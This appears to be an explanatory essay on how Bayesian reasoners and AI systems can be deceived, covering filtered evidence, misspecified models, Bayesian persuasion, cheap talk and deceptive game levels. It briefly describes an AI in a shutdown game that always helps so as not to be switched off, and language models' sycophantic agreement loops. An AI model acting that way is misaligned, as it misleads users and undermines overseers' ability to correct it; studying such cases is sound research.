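# How AI systems can be deceived by agents with more knowledge or more computing power

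## What it takes to deceive a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems act on information that other agents supply. A shopping assistant reads what sellers write about their goods, and a game-playing program watches its opponent's moves. Some of these agents want the system to believe something false. Their methods include altering an input so that a program misreads it, planting bad examples in training data, and tampering with the reward from which a program learns (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*).

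The usual standard of good reasoning under uncertainty is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. A *Bayesian agent*, which holds probabilities over hypotheses and revises them by this rule, has real protection against false conclusions, but only if it has a correct model of how its evidence reaches it. The easiest way to mislead such an agent is to make that model wrong.

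### What counts as deception

The dictionary meaning of "deceive", to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that it would include a white object that looks red in a certain light, and a speaker who honestly passes on a mistake. Many philosophers therefore require intention. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This does not require a lie, or even a statement. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday, in order to catch him. A person can also deceive by telling the truth. If Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk, and Trofim does, then Pavel has deceived him.

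Some philosophers add that the false belief must come by way of evidence. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes him believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, but he does if he writes a book that purports to prove their existence and Ben reads it. (The distinction becomes awkward for machines, whose developers can do both.)

It is less clear whether concealment counts as deception. If I hide part of the newspaper so that you never learn of a distant earthquake, I have kept a true belief from you without giving you a false one. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception. Others reply that ignorance is different from error, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Persuasion differs from deception because it may leave the audience with a more accurate view than before. A salesman who shows a buyer a genuine test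 result persuades her, but if he first threw away four failed tests, showing her the same result may deceive her.

Defining deception by intention is difficult for AI because people disagree about whether programs have intentions. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question with a functional definition borrowed from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits or might benefit the signaller. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition that doesn't require the target to have a mind. A target "accepts" a proposition when it acts as though the proposition were true, and an algorithm deceives when it causes a target to accept a falsehood that the algorithm itself does not operate on.

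Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to definitions of this kind with the example of a program controlled by two coin tosses. One toss decides whether the program will trade on insider information, and a separate toss decides whether it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs the program trades and does not admit it. A researcher who looked only at outcomes would call those runs deceitful, although nothing in the program selects the false report for its effect on anyone. The functional definition used by Chen and colleagues avoids this objection. It requires that a deceptive signal become more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, that it recur in similar situations, and that it demonstrably affect the receiver. The coins fail the first requirement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues,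 by contrast, that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead. But it also takes a functional view of what beliefs are, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

A functional definition can also be too broad. Ward and colleagues say that one agent has an incentive to deceive another about a fact if it has a reason to influence the other's decision, if that reason would disappear were the other to see the fact, and if the other would then act differently. This rules out an incentive to deceive someone about a fact they already observe, which seems right. However, the definition also covers their shutdown game, in which an AI is equally likely to share human preferences or not, and a human sees only whether it helps. An AI that wants to stay switched on always helps, so the human never switches it off, which is a mistake half the time. A human who understands the game still gives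 even odds to each kind of AI, so she lacks a true belief about which kind she faces but has not acquired a false one. In another of their examples, the "deceptive" AI withholds an intelligence report that it has not itself read. Ward and colleagues admit that the breadth of their definition suits anyone who wants strong guarantees of safety but merges deception with concealment.

The narrower sense is more useful for asking how reasoning goes wrong. A *deceiver* is an agent that causes a false belief for its own ends, and the *target* is the agent that forms that belief. The deceiver's signals depend on its interests and match the truth only incidentally, which matters much more to the target than whether the deceiver has anything like a human purpose.

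### Bayes' rule and its two protections

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis H a probability before it sees some evidence, the *prior*, and another afterwards, the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given evidence E, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. With two hypotheses, odds are easier to work with. The agent multiplies its prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

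Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 90% of the time, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. If the first flip lands heads, the agent multiplies the odds that the coin is loaded by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises the probability from 50% to about 64%. If it lands tails instead, the agent multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 17%.

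The agent can calculate its expected posterior before the next toss. It gives heads a 70% chance (the average of 90% and 50%), so its expected posterior is 0.7 × 64.3% + 0.3 × 16.7% = 50%, the same as its prior. This holds for any evidence, because averaging the posterior over all possible outcomes means summing P(E) × P(H | E), which equals the sum of P(H and E), which is P(H). Nobody can therefore design a test that an agent with a correct model should expect, on average, to move it towards a chosen conclusion, since if one result would count in favour of a hypothesis, some other result must count against it.

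An average still leaves room for bad luck, and the second protection limits how much. Let T be the true hypothesis and F a false one, and write L for P(E | F) / P(E | T), the factor by which the evidence favours the falsehood. Since T is true, each piece of evidence turns up with probability P(E | T). The average of L is therefore the sum, over all the evidence that might turn up, of

P(E | T) × P(E | F) / P(E | T)

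The two P(E | T) terms cancel, leaving the sum of P(E | F), which is at most 1 because the probabilities of different outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has a probability of at most 1/k of reaching k or more, since otherwise those cases alone would lift the average above 1. So the probability that the evidence favours a given falsehood over the truth by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k.

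To go from even odds to 95% confidence in the falsehood, an agent needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 19. The chance of this is at most 1/19, or a little over 5%. *How likely am I to be misled?* (Pruss, 2012) states the same bound in terms of the agent's final probability for the truth. An agent that starts at 50% has at most a p/(1 − p) chance of finishing with probability p or less in the truth, however carefully someone has set up the experiment to mislead it.

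Small errors can still be very common. Pruss imagines a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100 and slightly favours the number 1, picking it 2% of the time. An agent who runs the machine once to test whether it is biased will see some other number 98% of the time and become a little more confident that the machine is fair. But if the agent starts out 50% confident that the machine is biased, that confidence falls only to about 49.7%. Evidence cannot mislead both often and badly. The same bound applies to a long run of experiments, since one can treat the whole run as a single large experiment. It applies even if the experimenter stops as soon as the results suit him, provided he reports every result up to that point.

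### A source that reports only the heads

Deception is possible when the proviso about reporting fails. Suppose the same coin is in fact fair, and a source tosses it ten times, gets five heads and five tails, and truthfully reports only the five heads.

Suppose two targets hear the same report of five heads and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. One that thinks these were the only tosses multiplies its odds by 1.8 five times, a factor of 18.9, and its belief that the coin is loaded rises from 50% to about 95%. One that knows there were ten tosses can infer that the other five were tails. It multiplies its odds by 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.006, and its belief falls to about 0.6%.

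Both protections fail for the credulous target. No report from this source can lower its belief that the coin is loaded, because each head raises that belief and silence leaves it unchanged. The target does not notice, because it wrongly assumes that the source would report tails as readily as heads. The second protection fails because ten tosses of a fair coin give five or more heads 62% of the time. Under the bound, the chance of a factor as large as 18.9 should be at most 5.3%, but the real chance is nearly twelve times that. The derivation of the bound cancels P(E | T) in the target's calculation against the actual probability of the report. Here the two terms differ, because the target uses the probability of five heads in five tosses, while the actual probability is that of five or more heads in ten.

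Understanding what the source leaves out can protect the target even if it doesn't know the number of tosses. Suppose the target knows only that the source omits tails, and thinks any number of tosses up to a hundred equally likely. After learning of five heads, it assigns a probability of about 36% to the coin being loaded, which is closer to the truth than its starting estimate. A count of five slightly favours the fair coin because the count stays at five for two tosses on average with a fair coin, but for only 1.1 with the loaded one.

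The LessWrong forum's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) describes a coin that is biased to land either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Someone who never makes a false statement tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If this person would have reported those three tosses whatever they showed, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the person reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the same report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. The meaning of a report depends on how the reporter chose what to include, and a record of truthful statements doesn't show how they chose.

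A correct model is not a complete defence. A sender who chooses which investigation to run can steer even a target that knows exactly what the sender is doing. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. But under the first protection, the target's possible beliefs after the investigation must still average out to its prior belief, a limit that does not apply to the heads-only source.

### Hypotheses that the target does not have

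The credulous target considered "fair coin, full report" and "loaded coin, full report", but not "fair coin, tails left out". Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses an agent already has. A set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one is a *misspecified model*.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a misspecified model and applies the definition to AI agents. The definition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. It is the average, over those outcomes, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one, and it is zero when the prediction is perfect. An agent's model is misspecified if, for some action open to the agent, every hypothesis the agent can represent has a divergence above zero from the process that generates the consequences.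 With enough data, the agent settles on whichever available hypothesis has the smallest divergence.

In the coin example, a source that suppresses tails reports heads every time. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each report a probability of 0.5, a divergence of 0.69, and the loaded-coin hypothesis gives it 0.9, a divergence of 0.11. Both are wrong, but the loaded-coin hypothesis is less wrong, so the target converges on it. If the source continues to twenty tosses and reports only the ten heads, the target's belief in the loaded coin rises to 99.7%. Gathering more data, the usual advice to a doubtful reasoner, does harm when all the data come through the same filter.

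An agent's own actions can also produce data that mislead it. Xu and colleagues use a concept from the economists Esponda and Pouzo, an equilibrium in which an action produces evidence for a belief, and the belief leads the agent to repeat the action. Their example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. A model that does not distinguish approval from accuracy agrees with the user, receives approval, treats the approval as evidence that it was right, and keeps agreeing. This loop can arise without a deceiver, but a deceiver who controlled the feedback could create it on purpose.

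Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the models behaved safely only within narrow ranges of reward, surrounded by wide ranges in which misbehaviour was stable. They conclude that changing the rewards will often fail, and that developers must change what an agent is able to believe. The mathematics is better supported than its application to language models, because the central theorem assumes a Bayesian learner whose actions become optimal given its beliefs, and a language model may reproduce the predicted pattern for other reasons. Still, the coin example is consistent with their remedy, since rewarding accuracy would not have helped the credulous target as long as it could not consider that the coin might have no tail.

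An ideal Bayesian agent starts with every hypothesis. A *computationally bounded* agent, one with limited time, memory or processing, cannot work out everything that its information implies, let alone list every way the world might be. It starts with a short list of hypotheses and adds to it, often because somebody else has suggested a new one. Bayes' rule cannot make this addition. It multiplies the prior probability, so a hypothesis at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and the agent has to give the new hypothesis a probability by some other means. Someone who suggests a hypothesis can therefore influence which possibilities the agent considers.

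Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which pays 100 if a claim is true, and option B, which pays 100 if it is false. The agent gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, so A is worth 20 to it and B is worth 80. A speaker who wants it to pick A describes a scenario in which the claim would be 90% likely. The agent had not thought of this scenario, so it assigns the scenario a probability of 10% and scales everything else down to make room. The speaker then offers five more scenarios of the same kind, and the agent treats each the same way. The agent now gives the claim a 53% chance and picks A, although it has received no evidence. The speaker left out any number of equally plausible scenarios that would have made the claim less likely.

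The agent's obvious defense is to ask how likely the speaker would be to mention each scenario if it were false. Someone selling a product would be about as likely to mention it whether or not it were true, so the agent should give the suggestion almost no weight. An agent might also ignore every new hypothesis whose probability falls below some threshold. But a high threshold stops it from learning anything surprising, a low one leaves it open to deception by the next speaker, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. The extreme case is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for a few coins and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny probability of receiving it seems to justify paying. The agent's readiness to consider a stranger's hypothesis may be partly to blame, but an agent with unlimited computing power would also pay if there were no limit on how much it could value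 a reward. Limiting that value therefore seems to be at least part of the solution.

### Facts, computation and knowledge of the target

A deceiver may know facts that the target lacks (a *knowledge asymmetry*), as the source that saw the tails did. It may be able to do a calculation that the target cannot, or may already have done it (a *computational asymmetry*). Or it may understand how the target reasons. For example, the heads-only report works on a target that does not ask about missing tosses, and the six scenarios work on one that gives a tenth of its probability to any scenario it is asked to consider. These advantages often occur together, and one may be useless without another. For example, the source gains nothing from having seen the tails if the target knows there were ten tosses.

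A very capable AI system can still lack particular facts. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a machine whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics, and argue that much would remain hidden from it. Their main argument comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even a much more accurate initial measurement extends the forecast only a little. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical records. Chaos limits what the machine can predict about the future, but it can also lack facts about the present simply because it has not observed them. If a child has looked under a cup and the machine has not, the child knows what is there and the machine can only list the possibilities.

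A more capable agent is therefore not always better informed, and a weak agent with local knowledge may deceive a much stronger one. However, hidden facts often leave traces, and a capable agent will notice traces that a weaker one would miss, which is why some people expect clever AI systems to spot lies. This ability helps less when the deceiver also controls the traces. Heninger and Johnson add that parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable in principle, which would limit how well even a superintelligence could understand people and make them harder for it to manipulate.

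A reasoner can have every relevant fact and still lack the computing power to work out the truth. For example, an online card room might claim to shuffle at random but use a program that expands a secret number, 128 binary digits long, into the order of the deck. If the program is good, the decks pass every test of randomness that a player has time to run. The two kinds of shuffle are then *computationally indistinguishable*, which means that although they differ, no efficient procedure can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the secret number's length. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "program" for decks shuffled by the program and how often it does so for random decks. The advantage is negligible if, as the secret number gets longer, it shrinks faster than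 one over any fixed power of the number's length.

A Bayesian player who has seen a whole deck needs the probability of that exact order under each hypothesis. For an honest shuffle this is easy, since every order is equally likely. For the program it depends on whether any secret number produces that order, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. The player knows Bayes' rule and has both hypotheses, but cannot compute one of the numbers the rule requires. The house chose the secret number, so it knows every card before the deal. (That such programs exist is an unproven conjecture, though everyday encryption depends on it.) Unlimited computing power would expose the card room but would not recover any of the unreported tails. The claim that it would rule out deception altogether looks strongest in cases like the card room.

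## A judge who depends on a better-informed prosecutor

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender steers a target by choosing which investigation to run. The standard example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge reasons perfectly, knows how the prosecutor gathers evidence, and knows that he wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that in this example the prosecutor can still get the judge to convict twice as many defendants as are guilty.

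### An investigation with a known bias

Three in ten defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know this. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and she convicts by assumption.) The prosecutor doesn't know at the outset who is guilty. His advantage is that he decides what the judge will learn by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law then requires him to report the full result.

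Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty and is always right. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also reports it for three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. When the judge hears "guilty", she knows the chances are even, and she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows only 30 are guilty. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, which is 70% of the total, the same as if she had ignored the prosecutor.

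### Finding the best investigation

Since the judge's model is correct, her posteriors must average to her prior. Her belief in guilt ends at 50% with probability 0.6 and at zero with probability 0.4, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint, meaning that for any set of posteriors with the right average, some investigation produces them. The prosecutor can therefore choose which of these beliefs he wants the judge to hold and work backwards to the investigation. To find how often an innocent defendant must get a "guilty" report, he multiplies the judge's belief in innocence after that report by the overall probability of the report, then divides by the prior probability of innocence. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

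A graph of the prosecutor's chance of a conviction against the judge's belief in guilt shows which set of beliefs is best for him. The graph stays at zero until the belief reaches 0.5 and then jumps to one. If an investigation splits her belief between two values, his average chance of a conviction is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. His best possible chance is therefore the height at the prior of the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from zero to one as the belief goes from zero to 0.5. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, so no investigation can produce convictions more than 60% of the time.

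The shape of the graph also determines how much a sender should reveal. If it never bends upwards, revealing nothing is optimal, and if it never bends downwards, full disclosure is. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician. In their example, the lobbyist should pay for a fully revealing study if his preferred policy depends strongly enough on the facts, and for no study otherwise, so he never gains from a slanted one. In practice, industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, because lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or because the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

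The judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, but she is only just sure enough of guilt when she convicts, because stronger evidence would gain the prosecutor nothing. A car dealer can use the same method by frankly telling some customers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the others just willing enough to buy.

Any further evidence is valuable to the judge when she is on the borderline. Suppose she has a test that is right 90% of the time. If she uses it whenever she hears "guilty", she is right in 94% of all cases. A prosecutor who knows about the test would redesign his investigation to leave her belief that the defendant is guilty at either 10% or 90%. Convictions then fall to 38.5%, and she is right 90% of the time, the same as with the test alone, so his investigation still gives her no benefit.

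She can also benefit from a stricter standard of proof. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least c, where c is above 0.3, the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3/c of cases. With a standard of 90%, he gets convictions in 33% of cases, and she is right almost 97% of the time. She must be bound to this standard, because she would prefer to convict a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides could bind themselves completely, she could force full disclosure by promising to acquit unless she was certain of guilt.

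### A judge who takes the reports for honest

Now suppose that the prosecutor is free to lie, and that the judge wrongly believes he always tells the truth. He says "guilty" every time, so she convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time. If she ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time.

She need not be especially trusting for this to happen. If she thinks that he says "guilty" for a fraction q of innocent defendants, her belief in guilt after hearing the word is

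0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This is at least 50% as long as q is at most 3/7. A judge who suspects him of lying about two in every five innocent defendants therefore still convicts everyone. She knows he is dishonest but underestimates how often he lies.

Information cannot on average harm a judge whose model is correct, because she can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore say that limited rationality may be the cause if persuasion systematically harms its audience. The suspicious judge's only limitation is that she is wrong about how often the prosecutor lies.

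### When the prosecutor cannot bind himself

The prosecutor's success depends on *commitment*, which means that a sender binds itself to a way of reporting the facts before it learns them. Some institutions provide something close to this. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider only trials registered before any patients enrolled. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender does not need to promise to report everything if the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. A judge who knows this much treats silence as a sign that the result was unfavourable. The target that heard only about the heads lacked this protection because it did not know about the other tosses.

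Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. If the word "guilty" led to a conviction, the prosecutor would say it about every defendant, so it would carry no information and the judge would acquit. Without commitment, the share of defendants convicted therefore falls from 60% to zero. The judge is right 70% of the time in both cases, so only the prosecutor gains from binding himself. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than he can get with commitment, provided the receiver interprets his messages correctly.

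Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much. Suppose a mechanic knows how worn a car's brakes are on a scale from zero to one, and the owner initially considers every value equally likely. The owner wants the amount of repair work to match the wear, and the mechanic wants it to exceed the wear by b. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the work done and the amount they prefer.

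If b is 1/8, the owner cannot trust exact figures, because a mechanic who found wear of 0.4 would claim 0.525. But the mechanic can credibly say whether the wear is above or below a quarter. The owner responds with the midpoint of the range, ordering 1/8 of a full repair for "below" and 5/8 for "above". A mechanic who finds wear of exactly a quarter would like 3/8, halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which she orders. With any less wear he prefers the smaller job, and with any more he prefers the larger one, so he has no reason to lie.

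The same reasoning shows that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. When b is 1/20, three ranges can fit, divided at 2/15 and 7/15. When b is 1/4 or more, only one can fit, and the owner learns nothing from the mechanic's message. As their interests diverge, the mechanic is more tempted to claim the next range up, and only wider ranges can remove that temptation. Talk can also fail when their interests are close, because if the owner ignores everything the mechanic says, the mechanic has no reason to say anything informative.

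### Facts that a deceiver can and cannot hide

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that much of the theory assumes either that lying has no downside for the sender or that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Real deception is often possible but has a substantial downside for the deceiver. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) studies this case and applies its analysis to, among other examples, an attacker who sends false satellite-navigation signals to a drone.

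The deceiver knows a fact θ, such as one coordinate of the drone's position, on a scale from zero to one. It sends a report r, and the target chooses an action a. The target's cost is (a − θ)², so it wants to act on the true value. The deceiver wants it to act as though the value were higher by b, and pays more the further its report is from the truth. Its total cost is

(a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

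where k sets how expensive it is to misreport.

At the lower end of the scale, the deceiver exaggerates, but by a different amount for each fact. The target knows the deceiver's strategy and can work backwards from the report to the exact truth. Zhang and Zhu call this the undeceivable region. The deceiver cannot stop exaggerating, because a target that expects exaggeration would take an honest report to mean something lower. As θ rises the reports rise faster, until they reach the top of the scale. If all values of θ are equally likely, this happens at

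1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

With b at 1/8 and k at 0.1, the available reports run out at 0.31, so the target can learn the exact truth for at most the bottom 31% of the scale. Increasing k, the penalty for deception, raises this limit to 90% when k is ten times b, but never to 100%.

In the rest of the scale, called the deceivable region, the deceiver always sends the highest report, and the target learns only which range the fact lies in. In one of Zhang and Zhu's examples, b is again 1/8 but k is only 1/64, and the deceivable region covers the entire scale. The target still learns whether the fact is above or below a quarter, because several messages can carry the same report and the deceiver's choice among them reveals the range. These are the same two ranges as in the mechanic example, because the conflict of interest is the same size.

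Zhang and Zhu then let the target investigate by dividing each range at the midpoint and running a test that identifies the correct half 90% of the time. This lowers the target's expected cost from 0.04 to 0.02. The deceiver still sends the same reports, so the investigation makes the target's errors smaller but doesn't make any fact undeceivable. If the target treated every result as certain, a test that was right less than 75% of the time would leave it worse off than no test. Weighting the results by Bayes' rule would avoid this problem.

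"Deceivable" is a slightly misleading name for this region. The target correctly believes that the fact lies in the range and has no false belief about where in the range it is, so the deceiver has concealed the fact more than misrepresented it. In the undeceivable region, almost every report is false, but the target still learns the exact truth.

### Lying without deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes three concepts that are often confused in everyday language. A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes is false, given the accepted meaning of the words. This definition does not depend on how the audience interprets the statement, so an exaggeration is still a lie even when the listener corrects for it, as with inflated advertising that every buyer discounts.

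Sobel calls a message *deceptive* if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver with a belief closer to the truth. Formally, the belief the deceptive message produces is a mixture of the belief the other message would have produced and some belief that gives the truth zero probability. When there are only two possibilities, the other message would have made the receiver give the truth a higher probability. A message does *damage* if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. By these definitions, nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages.

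Suppose the prosecutor already knows who is guilty but has committed to the same pattern of reports. When he reports "guilty" for an innocent defendant, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50%, while a report of "innocent" would have reduced it to zero. Under the definitions, the "guilty" report is deceptive and does damage, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's pattern.

The courtroom prosecutor steers the judge without giving her a false belief about the odds. Of the 60 defendants who get a "guilty" report, half are guilty, just as she thinks. Her belief is correct for the group, but it leads her to convict 30 innocent people, whom she cannot tell apart from the guilty. Sobel makes the similar point that in cheap talk a rational receiver is not deceived on average, but particular messages still lead her to worse decisions. The prosecutor who always says "guilty" to a trusting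 judge does give her a false belief about the odds, and he counts as a deceiver on either definition.

Under Sobel's definition, whether a statement is deceptive depends heavily on what the receiver would have believed. The mechanic who says only "above a quarter" is not being deceptive if the owner would not have believed anything more precise. Both would benefit if the owner could see the wear for herself. Her uncertainty hurts the mechanic too, and without it he would get closer, on average, to the amount of work he wants.

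### Computing what to say

For small problems, the best scheme is easy to find by solving a *linear programme*, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can do this efficiently. In the courtroom, let x be the probability of a "guilty" report for a guilty defendant and y the probability for an innocent one. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y, the overall rate of "guilty" reports. The judge convicts on a "guilty" report only if 0.3x is at least as large as 0.7y. The solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7.

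The difficulty comes partly from the number of possible situations, which doubles with each yes-or-no detail of a case, so twenty details give more than a million. Finding the right words is also hard. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Wojtowicz that finding persuasive messages is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. This protects the target to some extent, because a sender who controls all the information may still be unable to work out how best to use it.

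When a deceiver can't commit to a strategy in advance, the target's beliefs depend on the deceiver's strategy, and the deceiver's best strategy depends on those beliefs. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) show how to solve one such game with a linear programme in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*. A defender knows which of several sites is valuable and assigns resources to one site at a time, while an attacker watches and moves towards its best guess. Resources assigned to a decoy may delay the attacker but don't protect the real site. The method treats the product of the attacker's belief and the defender's strategy as a single unknown, which makes the equations linear. In the resulting strategy, the defender uses decoys only when the delay is worth the resources.

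These calculations assume that the target responds optimally, and the prosecutor's best scheme leaves no margin for error. If the judge actually needs a 52% probability of guilt to convict, that scheme produces no convictions. But if the prosecutor allows for this and reports "guilty" for 39% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, he still gets convictions in about 57% of cases. In this example, a cautious prosecutor therefore loses few convictions to a small, unpredictable error by the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works when the sender is uncertain how the target will respond, with the sender's payoff averaged over the possible responses.

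Other errors are systematic. Sobel discusses a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász in which a receiver can pay to check a claim and wrongly thinks the sender may know what checking would cost. When checking is fairly cheap, the receiver assumes the low cost will discourage lying and checks too little. When checking is more expensive, the receiver expects more lies than there are and checks too much.

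Li and colleagues put language models in the roles of sender and receiver, with facts and messages written as ordinary text. In one game, a professor writes a recommendation letter for a student, and an employer decides whether to hire. Each side's strategy is a prompt for its model. The algorithm starts with a few prompts for each side, calculates an equilibrium among them, searches for a new prompt that does better against the other side's current mixture, adds it and repeats. Li and colleagues report that this reproduces the theoretical results in classic problems and finds effective persuasion strategies in more complex ones, including courtroom dialogues. These results are evidence that language models can play the game when an algorithm optimises both sides. They are weaker evidence about a model in ordinary use, which may have had no chance to adapt its strategy to a sender that has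 optimised its messages.

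## Trapped planners and a beaten Go program in games with nothing hidden

The prosecutor could steer the judge because he controlled what she learned. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so neither has a private fact to hide or distort. They can still mislead each other, because the consequences of a position follow from the rules but usually take too long to work out.

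In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) study simple video games in which a program can see the full state of the game and use a copy of the rules to simulate any sequence of moves. They argue that nobody could deceive such a program if it had unlimited computing power, because it would simulate every possible sequence, calculate how well each would turn out on average, and pick the best.

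The argument also works for a game like Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A program that searched every line of play to its end could find the move that guarantees the best result whatever the opponent does, without knowing what the opponent was planning.

A player still needs to know the true position and rules, and computing power cannot supply these if someone hides them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that withholding or falsifying information can be a very effective way to deceive, but they leave games that allow it out of their study.

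No real program has enough computing power to search these video games or Go exhaustively. In the video games, a program has six possible actions each turn, so there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible sequences of twenty turns. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Programs therefore take shortcuts, and every shortcut relies on an assumption about what games are usually like. Someone who knows the assumption can build a situation in which it is false.

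### Greed, smoothness and generality

Many programs look only a short way ahead and assume that early rewards lead towards later ones. Anderson and colleagues call a game in which this assumption fails a *greed trap*. In their game SisterSaviour, the player finds three hostages guarded by enemies it cannot yet defeat. The player earns two points for killing a hostage and one point for rescuing a hostage. But a player that rescues all three gains the power to defeat the enemies, for 14 points each, while a player that kills the hostages loses the game. A program that looks only a few moves ahead will prefer to kill the hostages.

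Other programs look further ahead but sample only some of the possible futures. A common method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, tries out continuations of each move and samples more from moves whose earlier continuations went well. This assumes that good plans tend to resemble other good plans. A *smoothness trap* exploits this assumption by hiding the best plan among terrible ones. In the first level of DeceptiZelda, a short, safe route leads to an exit and earns about two points. Another route runs through a corridor of deadly spiders to an exit worth ten. If only one in a hundred sampled routes survives the corridor, those samples average about a tenth of a point, so the program turns back before it finds the one that works.

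A program can also save effort by learning general rules, such as "collect this kind of object". In a *generality trap*, the rule is correct except in a few critical cases. In WaferThinMints, each piece of cheese earns a point, but the tenth kills the player, so the best plan is to eat nine and stop.

Anderson and colleagues tested 36 programs, most of them entries to a competition for general game-playing software, ten times on each of eleven levels. For every level they defined a "rational path", usually as reaching a minimum score that only the better plan can achieve. The programs found this path in about 27% of all runs. They found it in only 4 and 13 of 360 runs on the two DeceptiZelda levels, and in 14 of 360 on SisterSaviour. The level with the cheese was much easier, with 235 successes, probably because a program that searches afresh at every turn has no general rule that could mislead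 it. Three programs that did reasonably well on other levels succeeded on this one only once in their thirty combined runs, which suggests that they relied on such a rule.

Some of these failures may not be mistakes. When the designers added an exit that won the game immediately, the number of programs that ever collected all nine points fell from 26 to 8. A program that leaves early may have overlooked the extra points, or it may rank winning above scoring.

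### Do better shortcuts bring worse weaknesses?

Anderson and colleagues argue that as a program becomes more sophisticated and better at exploiting what is typical of its environment, it becomes more susceptible to atypical situations. They connect this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, so a method that gains on one class of problems must lose on another.

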